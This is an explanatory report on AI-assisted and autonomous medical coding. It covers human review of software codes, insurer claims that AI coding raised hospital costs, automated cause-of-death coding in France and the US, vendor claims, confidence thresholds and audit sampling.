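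Even with independent errors, it is difficult for the coder to choose the right code. Only the coder is right in 8% of cases, and only the software in 18%. To beat the software, the coder has to keep their own code in most of the 8% and accept the software's in most of the 18%. If the coder does the first 65% of the time and the second 64%, as the dermatologists did with CORA, the pair is right in about 89% of cases, slightly less than the software alone. An expert can fail by trusting the software too much or too little. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes the first problem. Its 19 veterinary radiologists improved only marginally with an AI that was better than they were, because they also followed its wrong advice.

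Coding networks trained on coders' past work probably repeat many of those coders' errors, which leaves less for a reviewer to correct. A general language model that looks codes up may make more unusual mistakes that a coder can spot. Among the coders who used CliniCoCo, only the interns did worse than the model alone, as one would expect from the meta-analysis, but the groups were tiny.

A reviewer can also improve accuracy by using information the software lacks. If the software processes only the discharge summary, the reviewer can check the nursing notes. If the whole record is ambiguous, the reviewer can ask the doctor, who may remember what happened. But a reviewer who only rereads the same summary quickly has little to add.

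### Should people stop reviewing some tasks?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI in several kinds of medical thinking, such as diagnosis and choosing tests. If so, keeping a person to correct the AI would probably make care worse. They expect AI alone to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone.

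They give two main reasons. First, people often distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, and experts are the most distrustful. Second, people may lose skills they stop using, as has already happened to some doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. In the formula, distrust raises f and loss of skill lowers c, so the break-even point would fall over time even if the software stayed the same. The essay also compares this to chess, where teams of people and computers could once beat computers alone but no longer could by 2017.

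Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out that the four authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies because 80 used older versions of ChatGPT, yet one of their own main examples is the 92% GPT-4 scored in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Their reliance on an older model is a weak reason to doubt their conclusion, though, since current models are much better. Their conclusion excludes radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

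The strongest objection is that in the written cases, someone has already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and picked out the relevant facts. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of their trial, that their cases assumed this work had been done. *Beyond autonomy* makes the same point about AMIE, which did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of diagnostic conversation, but in text chats with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for the outcome. The article therefore argues for using AI as a teammate.

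This objection applies less to coding, because much of a coder's work is reading a finished record. The coders in the study by Mustafa and colleagues were at a disadvantage because they saw only the summary. A hospital could fix this by giving both the coder and the software the full record, and such a test would be close to the real job. The coder's only remaining advantage in information would be the ability to ask the doctor.

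The case for dropping human review is strongest for codes that follow directly from a clear statement in the record, if tests show that these codes are more accurate without review than with it. The case is much weaker when documents conflict or the doctor has not recorded a diagnosis, because someone then has to ask the doctor.

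## Hospital records and insurance claims: what happened after adoption

Hospital records and insurance claims cover far more stays than any trial, and they show what happened to payments. They are harder to interpret because a claim lists the codes but not whether software proposed them, whether anyone checked them, or whether the patient's record supports them. Someone has to go back to the record to find that out.

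### Stays coded twice in Liège and Kaohsiung

In a 2026 poster, *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo compared human coders' codes with those of a commercial program, Solventum 360, for 18,515 stays from 2025 at the university hospital in Liège, Belgium. They used each set of codes to work out the payment group and severity level, which both affect a Belgian hospital's funding. For part of the comparison, the hospital went back to the patient records.

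The coders' and the software's codes led to the same payment group in 10,312 stays, or 56%. The researchers then selected 2,563 stays that the software had rated more severe than the coders had. They asked 25 professional coders to check whether the software's diagnoses were real or made up.

The coders confirmed many of the diagnoses. They must have rejected others, because the researchers concluded that the software is not reliable alone. The poster gives no count of either, so "many" could mean 40% or 90%. The researchers favour combining people and software because the coders had missed real diagnoses and the software suggested some that a person had to reject.

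They estimate that the extra diagnoses raised the hospital's "justified capacity" by 15%, or 7.67 beds. This is roughly the number of beds that the funding rules credit to a hospital based on how ill its patients are, so the hospital gains funding rather than physical beds. The two figures are inconsistent if both apply to all 18,515 stays. At the average of 5.79 days, those stays fill about 294 beds, and 7.67 beds is 2.6% of that, so the 15% probably refers to a smaller group.

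The review could also only raise severity, because the coders did not recheck stays that the software had rated as less severe. In those stays, they might have found unsupported codes entered by their colleagues. A check in both directions would probably have produced a smaller gain.

At a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, software had the opposite effect on payment. Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, compared an older neural network with coders on 2,632 stays from early 2023, leaving out patients who had procedures. The payment weights differed significantly in 12 of the 35 departments they tested, and the software's weight was lower in 11 of those. These are some of the averages:

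| Department | Stays | Weight from software's codes | Weight from coders' codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation | 47 | 0.85 | 1.21 |
| Heart and blood vessel surgery | 24 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Neurosurgery | 151 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Neurology | 366 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Chest medicine | 181 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The main reason seems to be that the software often missed the main diagnosis. Its codes did not include the coder's main diagnosis in 28% of stays, and it failed to code a main diagnosis in half of the stays for heart and blood vessel surgery. Some surgeons had written test results or previously treated conditions into the discharge diagnosis, which caused the software to make errors. Its agreement with coders on the broad disease category (1 is perfect) was 0.87 for infections and 0.85 for respiratory diseases, but 0.51 for hormonal and metabolic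 diseases.

Lu and colleagues suggest using the software in departments where the weights did not differ significantly, such as cardiology and urology. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the software codes accurately. Orthopaedics had weights of 0.40 and 0.52, but the difference was not significant because the department had only 13 stays. Averages can also be similar because errors cancel out. Across all departments, the software's codes matched the coder's completely in only 17% of stays.

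Coding software therefore does not always raise bills. In Kaohsiung, a coder who corrected the software's mistakes would usually have earned the hospital more money, whereas in Liège, removing a false diagnosis would have reduced the hospital's income.

### The estimate of $942 million

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) is a federation of 31 US health insurers that cover more than 100 million people. In September 2026 it published an estimate of what more complex hospital coding had cost them. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) gives the figure as $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, or a little under $5 per person covered per year. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of it, about 70%.

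Among patients having major bowel surgery, secondary diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and those of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. Without the starting rates, it is hard to know how many more patients received these diagnoses, since a 55% rise could be from 2% to 3.1% or from 20% to 31%. Hospitals also coded more anaemia but did not give more blood transfusions. BCBSA took this as a sign that the software was finding more billable conditions and that patients were no sicker.

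Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, explain how an earlier BCBSA estimate, published in March, was calculated. They used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only admissions in payment groups with more than one severity tier, such as pneumonia. They called an admission complex if its codes put it in a higher tier. They then calculated what the 2024–25 admissions would have cost if the share of complex ones had stayed at its 2022–23 level, and subtracted that from the actual cost.

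For example, suppose insurers pay $20,000 for a complex admission and $14,000 for a simple one. If the complex share of 1,000 admissions rises from 50% to 55%, the 50 additional complex admissions add 50 × $6,000, or $300,000, to the cost. A general rise in prices does not affect this figure. But the figure includes the whole shift, whether the patients were sicker, the coders had become more thorough or the codes were false.

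To tell these causes apart, Wennberg and colleagues looked at anaemia after childbirth. They compared hospitals where this code had become more than 30% more common with all the others:

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coded, fast-growing hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion given, fast-growing hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia coded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
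| Transfusion given, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growing hospitals began at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up could explain a rise to about 8%, but it is a poor explanation for the further rise to 12.3%. Transfusions are also a crude check, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron. Coded anaemia would rise with hardly any increase in transfusions whether hospitals were inventing cases or had begun to record mild ones.

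An audit of patients' charts gives better evidence. At one hospital group, the share of maternity admissions with this anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. The local Blue Cross insurer reviewed maternity cases there with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the group's maternity patients had the anaemia.

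However, this was one of the most extreme hospital groups in the country, and the auditor had a financial interest. The brief does not give the number of charts, name the criteria or report a similar audit at an ordinary hospital, where many cases might fail the same criteria. The code is also a small part of the total. Wennberg and colleagues put the extra cost of anaemia in maternity care at $22 million, while the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs* estimated $663 million for inpatients and at least another $1.67 billion for outpatients.

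The link to AI is weaker still. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used coding software, so they relied on timing, surveys of adoption and companies' press releases. They also cite studies in which the severity of coded admissions rose between 2012 and 2019, when people did most of the coding. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that Luke Chalker, who leads data science at BCBSA, told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI is "playing a role". Many questions remain unanswered after the March research, according to Digital Health Insights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026).

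A stronger study would identify when each hospital started using the software and compare the change in its codes with the change at similar hospitals that had not started yet. If coding rose at the same pace in both groups, the software would be an unlikely cause.

### Sicker patients or better records

The American Hospital Association (AHA) rejects BCBSA's account, and had already set out its case in August in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It argues that hospitals are treating sicker patients because patients are older and have more chronic disease, and because simpler cases have moved to outpatient care. It also says that coding rules have changed. The AHA accuses insurers of using automated edits to cut payments without reading the records, and of exaggerating their own members' illnesses when that pays.

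The AHA cites as evidence a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. This index is the average payment weight of a hospital's patients, and the weights depend on the codes. The index would rise whether patients became sicker or hospitals coded the same patients more aggressively, so the dispute cannot be settled with it. Length of stay, deaths or laboratory results would be better measures because coders do not choose them.

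An ageing population is also a poor explanation for sudden jumps at a few hospitals. In the March analysis, the share of complex admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in under three years at the 10% of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest. Selecting hospitals by their growth exaggerates the contrast, because some will always have larger increases by chance, but it is hard to believe that their patients aged so much faster than everyone else's.

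Better coding is a more convincing alternative explanation for the rise. Software companies see the rise as a correction of years of incomplete records, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. According to HFMA (2026), the association of health care finance managers, a hospital-side expert made a similar argument about the March estimate. The Liège study partly supports this view, because coders there confirmed many diagnoses that their colleagues had missed.

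Even BCBSA partly accepts this. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters there "may be an ...". Hashmi still thought that upcoding, meaning coding a patient as sicker than the record justifies, was the more likely explanation when similar hospitals with similar patients diverge. Both are probably happening, but nobody has measured how much of each there is.

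### Why review might not have stopped the rise

Nobody has published how many of the codes behind the $942 million were checked by a person. The AHA calls human validation "essential" to accurate coding, which suggests that coders reviewed many of them. In a late-2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital organisations, which Wennberg and colleagues cite, 45% were testing or fully using autonomous coding, so some codes may have been submitted without an individual check.

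Even careful review would not have kept the total number of codes down. Suppose that in 1,000 stays the software suggests 100 real diagnoses that coders would have missed and 50 false ones. Careful coders who accept 95 of the real ones and 10 of the false ones add 105 codes, about 90% of which are right. If they accepted every suggestion, they would add 150 codes, and a third of those would be wrong. Either way, the claims would show a sharp rise in secondary diagnoses.

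Those coders could check codes against a record that a person had written. Many hospitals now also use ambient scribes, which listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft a longer note, which coding software then searches for diagnoses. If the scribe turns a passing remark into a diagnosis and the doctor signs the note without noticing, the code will still match the note when a coder checks it. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* points out that it is hard to verify what anyone said once the recording has been deleted.

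Secondary diagnoses based on a single blood test, which BCBSA considers particularly easy for AI to detect, raise a similar problem. If the software prompts doctors to add them, a hospital can follow the rule on test results and still have a large rise in these diagnoses, especially if doctors agree without much thought.

### Wrong codes and permissible ones

Insurers tend to group together codes that differ a great deal under the rules. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* explains that private insurers have to follow the same official guidelines as Medicare. A secondary diagnosis must have affected the patient's care, but nothing in the guidelines' definition requires a transfusion for anaemia. Applied to a patient with a low blood count after childbirth, the rules give these results:

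| What happened | Do the coding rules allow the code? | Who could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The blood count was low, but no doctor diagnosed anaemia | No | The coder |
| The doctor noted anaemia, but nobody evaluated, treated or monitored it | No | The coder |
| The doctor diagnosed anaemia, but the patient did not meet clinical criteria for it | Usually, because the code follows the doctor's statement | The doctor, or a clinician who audits the chart |
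| The doctor diagnosed mild anaemia correctly and ordered another blood test | Yes | Only whoever sets the payment rules |

The Blue Cross audit counted cases that failed clinical criteria. Many may belong in the third row, where the diagnosis is doubtful but the coder followed the rules. A coder who doubts a diagnosis can query the doctor but has no authority to overrule the answer.

The last row covers codes that are correct but expensive. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and had gone unrecorded, but that some "don't influence the patient's care" and still raise payment. The rules allow such a code if the condition led to even one cheap test, but not if it had no effect on care. Reviewing more of these codes would not save insurers money. To do that, Medicare or a private insurer would have to pay less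 for the diagnosis or require evidence of treatment before paying more.

Some insurers accept that these disputes are usually not about fraud. J.B. Sobel, a doctor at BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee, told state legislators that the discrepancies the company had found were not, in its view, fraudulent, according to the company's *Sharing insights on medical claims accuracy*.

### Audits and lawsuits over insurers' codes

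In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private companies run, insurers themselves gain from extra diagnoses. CMS pays them a monthly amount for each member, which is higher for members with more serious diagnoses. In a letter to CMS, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) cites official figures of 32.8 million members and $462 billion in spending for 2024. According to the AHA's fact sheet, MedPAC reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to the plans.

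Federal auditors check codes that are especially prone to error. In March 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, which examined codes from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama. HHS OIG estimated $7 million in overpayments and asked the insurer to repay them, look for similar errors after the audit period and improve its checks. The insurer disputed some of the findings. Because the auditors chose high-risk diagnoses, their results cannot show how often codes are wrong in general.

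The AHA also points to two court cases from 2026. In March, Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations of upcoding. In May, Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare, which it accuses of defrauding the state's public insurance programme of $100 million. Neither the settlement nor the lawsuit proves the allegations. The AHA, which has its own dispute with insurers, does not mention AI in either case, so the cases are evidence about the incentive to over-code, not about software.

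Insurers' chart reviews show how that incentive can lead to overpayment even when the added codes are accurate. In a chart review, people or software search old records for diagnoses that the doctors' claims left out. Suppose a plan's claims lack 100 diagnoses that its members have and include 100 that they do not have. The errors cancel out, so the total is right. If the plan's reviewers then find 80 of the missing diagnoses and never look for false ones, every code they add is correct, but the plan now bills for 80 more diagnoses than its members have.

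The same thing can happen in a hospital whose software only suggests additions, unless its coders also have time to look for codes to delete.

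## Systems that issue final codes without case-by-case review

Some organisations let software issue final codes without a person checking each one. Statistics offices have done this for decades with causes of death, and several US companies now sell software that does it for medical bills. People still code the cases the software rejects, and may check a sample of the rest.

### How software codes a death certificate

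On a death certificate, a doctor or coroner records the chain of conditions that led to the death. Software gives each condition an ICD code and then picks the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. *Combining a deep-learning-based approach* (Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 55-year-old woman whose certificate lists cardiorespiratory arrest, fluid around the lungs, cancer that had spread to the lungs, and breast cancer. The underlying cause is breast cancer, coded C50.9.

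Coding a death certificate is much easier than coding a hospital stay, because the certificate has only a few short lines and most statistics use only the underlying cause of death.

Many countries use a program called Iris to code causes of death from death certificates. It standardises the wording, looks up each phrase in a dictionary, and then applies the international rules for choosing the underlying cause. If it cannot match a phrase or the rules give no clear answer, it rejects the certificate.

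The US has used its own program, MedCoder, since June 2022. According to the CDC's page *MedCoder*, a machine-learning model codes the most frequent causes of death, and an older program with explicit rules then picks the underlying cause. MedCoder rejects complex causes and those often miscoded, which then go to people.

MedCoder codes over 85% of deaths automatically, up from 70–75% with the previous system, according to the US health department's public description (HHS, *MedCoder*). CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* puts the figure at nearly 90%. ONS, the UK's statistics office, has used software to code about 80% of deaths in England and Wales since 1993. Its coders handle every death that went to an inquest because the software could not code the coroners' free text.

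Other countries automate less. Iris codes about 65% of doctor-certified deaths in Australia, according to *Enhancing Australian Mortality Data to Meet Future Health Information Demands*, and about half of all deaths in Sweden, according to *The Swedish cause of death register*. These figures date from 2022 and 2017, so the current shares may be higher.

The certificates that software rejects may not always go to a coder. In May 2026, a working group of US state records offices discussed AI as one alternative to sending records to the national statistics centre for manual coding, according to CDC's *NVSS Newsletter June 2026* (2026).

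### France's neural network

France has already taken that step. Iris could not code 38% of its certificates for 2018 and 2019, and there were too few coders to do the rest by hand. The national centre for cause-of-death statistics therefore trained a neural network on millions of certificates from 2011 onwards. Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*, describe how the centre coded the deaths of 2023:

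| Who or what chose the final codes | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 399,000 | 62% |
| Neural network | 133,000 | 21% |
| Coders, for certificates picked at random | 47,000 | 7% |
| Coders, for certificates the network was likely to get wrong | 41,000 | 6% |
| Coders, for sensitive deaths and corrections after checks | 7,000 | 1% |
| Nobody, because no certificate arrived | 13,000 | 2% |

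The sensitive deaths include those of mothers, some children and people with HIV.

Boulet and colleagues tested this method on older and recent certificates whose codes they already had. For 96.6% of them, it gave the same underlying cause, down to the full code, as the traditional combination of Iris and coders. But this figure counts as a match every certificate that Iris or a coder handled. On the certificates that Iris had rejected, the network alone matched the coders' results only 81.7% of the time.

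Coders took many of the hardest of those certificates, and the network agreed with coders on about 87% of the rest (calculated from the published totals). At that rate, about 18,000 of the 133,000 deaths it coded in 2023 have a different full code from the one a coder would have chosen. Some of these codes may still be reasonable, since coders also disagree with each other.

For deaths in 2018 and 2019, overall agreement was 93.4%. The network alone was about as accurate then as in 2023, but human coders handled only 3% of certificates, compared with 15% in 2023. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from sending more certificates to human coders.

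Iris makes mistakes too. Coders checked 3,843 doubtful-looking certificates that Iris had coded and changed the underlying cause in 39% of them. One recurring problem was the French word "sur" ("on"), which Iris can read as a causal link between two conditions. The centre picked out 936 certificates where that reading seemed wrong, and coders changed the underlying cause in 89% of them. Once someone had recognised this pattern, a simple search could find the affected certificates.

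### Why statisticians accept the errors

Cause-of-death codes are used mainly to count deaths, and some coding errors cancel out in the totals. If the software wrongly moves 100 deaths from heart disease to lung disease and 100 others the opposite way, both totals are still right. But errors that mostly go one way make the totals too high or too low. In the French test, the method counted 2% too many deaths from dementia, 1.7% too few from kidney disease and 6.3% too few in a small group of "other external causes". A 2% error hardly matters in overall national statistics, but it could mislead a researcher looking for a small change from one year to the next. The French database therefore records how each certificate was coded, so researchers can leave out the codes assigned by the network.

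Another reason is that the rules are explicit. ONS points out that applying them by computer makes the statistics more consistent and easier to compare between years and countries. This argument applies better to Iris than to the French network, which can output a different underlying cause from the one the rules would give. MedCoder is in between, because it uses machine learning to code the individual conditions but rules to select the underlying cause.

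Finally, nobody gets paid more for a death from kidney disease than for one from heart disease, so there is no financial pressure to prefer one code. HHS classifies MedCoder as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety. By contrast, each hospital bill has to be right, the rules require judgement about what affected the patient's care, and extra codes can bring in money.

### Billing software sold as autonomous

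In 2026, AKASA, a California company that sells generative AI for hospital billing, launched software for coding inpatient stays (AKASA, 2026). The company says the software codes complex stays in under 90 seconds without human involvement, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for a coder (Pennic, 2026). The software also looks for gaps in the record and identifies questions that a doctor still has to answer.

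AKASA also says that its software matched or beat expert coders in blinded third-party tests. The tests covered the payment group, the main diagnosis, quality measures and whether conditions were present on admission. The types of stay tested make up 65% to 85% of a hospital's inpatient volume, so the results do not apply to the rest. A correct payment group also does not prove that every secondary diagnosis is correct, because a false complication does not change the group if the patient has a real one of the same level.

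AKASA says its models process about one in ten US hospital discharges. That is not the share it codes autonomously, because the company already sold software that reviews codes before billing.

Other companies describe their products in different ways:

| Company | What it says the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| XpertDox | Codes over 91% of cases "touchless" | Presumably handles the other cases, up to 9% |
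| Arintra | Codes autonomously within Epic, a widely used electronic record system | Depends on how the hospital sets it up |
| Oracle Health | Suggests charge codes from the conversation between doctor and patient | The clinician reviews, edits and confirms every suggestion |

The XpertDox figure comes from *XpertDox Raises $20M to Scale Neuro-Symbolic AI Medical Coding* (Pennic, 2026). Arintra raised $25 million in August, according to *Arintra Secures $25M to Scale GenAI Autonomous Medical Coding* (Pennic, 2026). Unlike the others, Oracle's product is computer-assisted coding, because nothing goes on the bill until a clinician confirms it. The word "automated" comes from the headline, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review* (Pennic, 2026).

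All of these statements come from vendors. In the closest evaluation by a hospital, from Liège, Heirman and colleagues judged another company's software unreliable on its own. AKASA sells a different product in a different payment system, so that finding does not refute its claims. But a buyer should still ask AKASA how many charts it tested, how the testers chose them, and who set the reference codes.

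### Confidence scores and thresholds

Autonomous coding usually depends on a confidence score. The software codes a chart (one patient's record for one stay or visit) and estimates the probability that its codes are right. If the estimate is above a threshold, the codes go straight to the bill; otherwise, the chart goes to a human coder.

Suppose 600 of a hospital's 1,000 charts pass the threshold. If the software codes 98% of those correctly, 12 wrong charts go out unreviewed. Human coders might do worse. If they made mistakes on 5% of the same charts, they would send out 30 wrong ones.

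The 98% is an average, and charts just above the threshold are usually coded less accurately. For example, the 500 charts with the highest confidence might be 99% right and the next 100 only 93% right. The first group would then contain 5 wrong charts and the second group 7. If the hospital raised the threshold to send those 100 charts to coders, and the coders got them right, it would prevent 7 of the 12 unseen errors.

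A vendor can present the same result in several ways. A "touchless" rate of 91% means that 910 of 1,000 charts pass without review, but 9 or 91 of those could be wrong, depending on whether the software is right on 99% or 90% of them. "98% accurate" can also refer to either charts or single codes. If each chart has 8 codes and each code has a 98% chance of being right, about 15% of charts contain an error (assuming independent errors). That would be about 90 of the 600 charts, compared with 12 if 98% of charts were right.

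The share of coders' time the hospital saves will also be lower than the touchless rate, because the charts left for coders are the difficult ones. If the 600 easy charts take 5 minutes each and the 400 hard ones take 20, automating the easy 60% saves only 27% of the coders' time.

### Why a threshold may fail at another hospital

A confidence threshold works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that the software codes about 95% of the charts it scores at 95% correctly. To check this, a hospital can have coders code a few hundred charts without seeing the software's answers. It can then group the charts by confidence score, count how many the software got right in each group, and set the threshold at a score above which the software is accurate enough.

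The result holds only for charts like those in the test. At another hospital, doctors may copy old diagnoses into each new note or use abbreviations that the software misreads. The software may assign equally high confidence scores there and still pass 600 of 1,000 charts, but be right on only 90% of them. That hospital would send out 60 wrong charts instead of 12, with the same touchless rate. The confidence scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would be too high. The Kaohsiung team's models were likewise less accurate on records from Taitung.

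Calibration can also drift within one organisation. For each certificate that Iris had rejected, the French centre estimated the probability that the network's underlying cause would match a coder's. It then sent the certificates with the lowest estimates to coders, aiming for at least 97% agreement in every category of a European list of causes of death. It expected to reach this target in every category, but its later test found that 11 had missed it. Three of these, including blood diseases and deaths of undetermined intent, fell below 95%.

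The centre had not re-estimated its confidence model that year, which may have contributed to the shortfall. Boulet and colleagues instead mention chance and the movement of certificates between categories as possible reasons. The previous year had been worse, with 34 categories below the target. Boulet and colleagues could detect the shortfall only because they had coders' answers to compare with the network's. A hospital that stops coding such charts by hand can no longer make that comparison.

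### Checking a sample

A hospital can still compare machine codes with human codes by having an auditor recode a random sample of the charts that nobody reviewed. If the auditor checks 300 charts and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. If 1% of charts were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When the auditor finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of charts checked.

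Even an error rate at the 1% limit would mean 180 wrong charts a year in a hospital that passes 18,000. The limit also holds only if the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them can rule out only error rates above about 2%. To avoid automation bias, the auditor should code the chart before seeing the software's codes.

The overall error rate can also be low when one department's rate is high. If only 15 of the 300 charts come from heart surgery and all 15 are correct, the error rate there could still be as high as 18%. A hospital that suspects a problem in heart surgery has to draw a separate, larger sample from that department.

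Sampling and case-by-case review catch different errors. If the auditor checks 5% of the 600 charts that passed, the sample of 30 will contain, on average, fewer than one of the 12 wrong charts, so at least 11 usually stay on the bill. A coder who reviewed all 600 charts and caught half of the errors would correct 6. But at 30 minutes per chart, the coder would need 300 hours and the auditor 15. The coder might also introduce errors into some correct charts, and at 98% accuracy the software may already be past the break-even point for review.

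| Kind of error | Coder who reviews every chart | Auditor who recodes a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One-off mistake in one chart | Can correct it before the bill goes out | Misses it 19 times out of 20 |
| Phrase that the software misreads in 2% of charts | Sees it occasionally and may accept it each time | Will probably see it within 150 sampled charts, after which one correction to the software fixes later cases |
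| Wrong code that looks plausible | May accept it because the software suggested it | Has a better chance of noticing it, if the software's codes are hidden at first |
| Doubtful diagnosis by the doctor | Can query the doctor before billing | Can query the doctor only after billing |

Sampling is slow if a hospital has few charts. At 30 a month, the auditor needs ten months to reach 300, and the software or the code list may change in the meantime. It would make sense to check far more charts in the first weeks after such a change. Because the auditor finds errors after the bill has gone out, a US hospital may have to look for similar cases and repay Medicare.

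An auditor can find more errors per hour by choosing charts that are likely to be wrong. In the French test, coders changed the underlying cause chosen by the network in about 18 of every 100 certificates picked at random and 37 of every 100 picked because the network's confidence was low. The centre also searches for implausible combinations, such as prostate cancer in a woman. But neither method will find a plausible mistake that the software makes with high confidence, as may happen when a new code replaces an old one. The hospital also needs a random sample to find those errors and measure how common they are.
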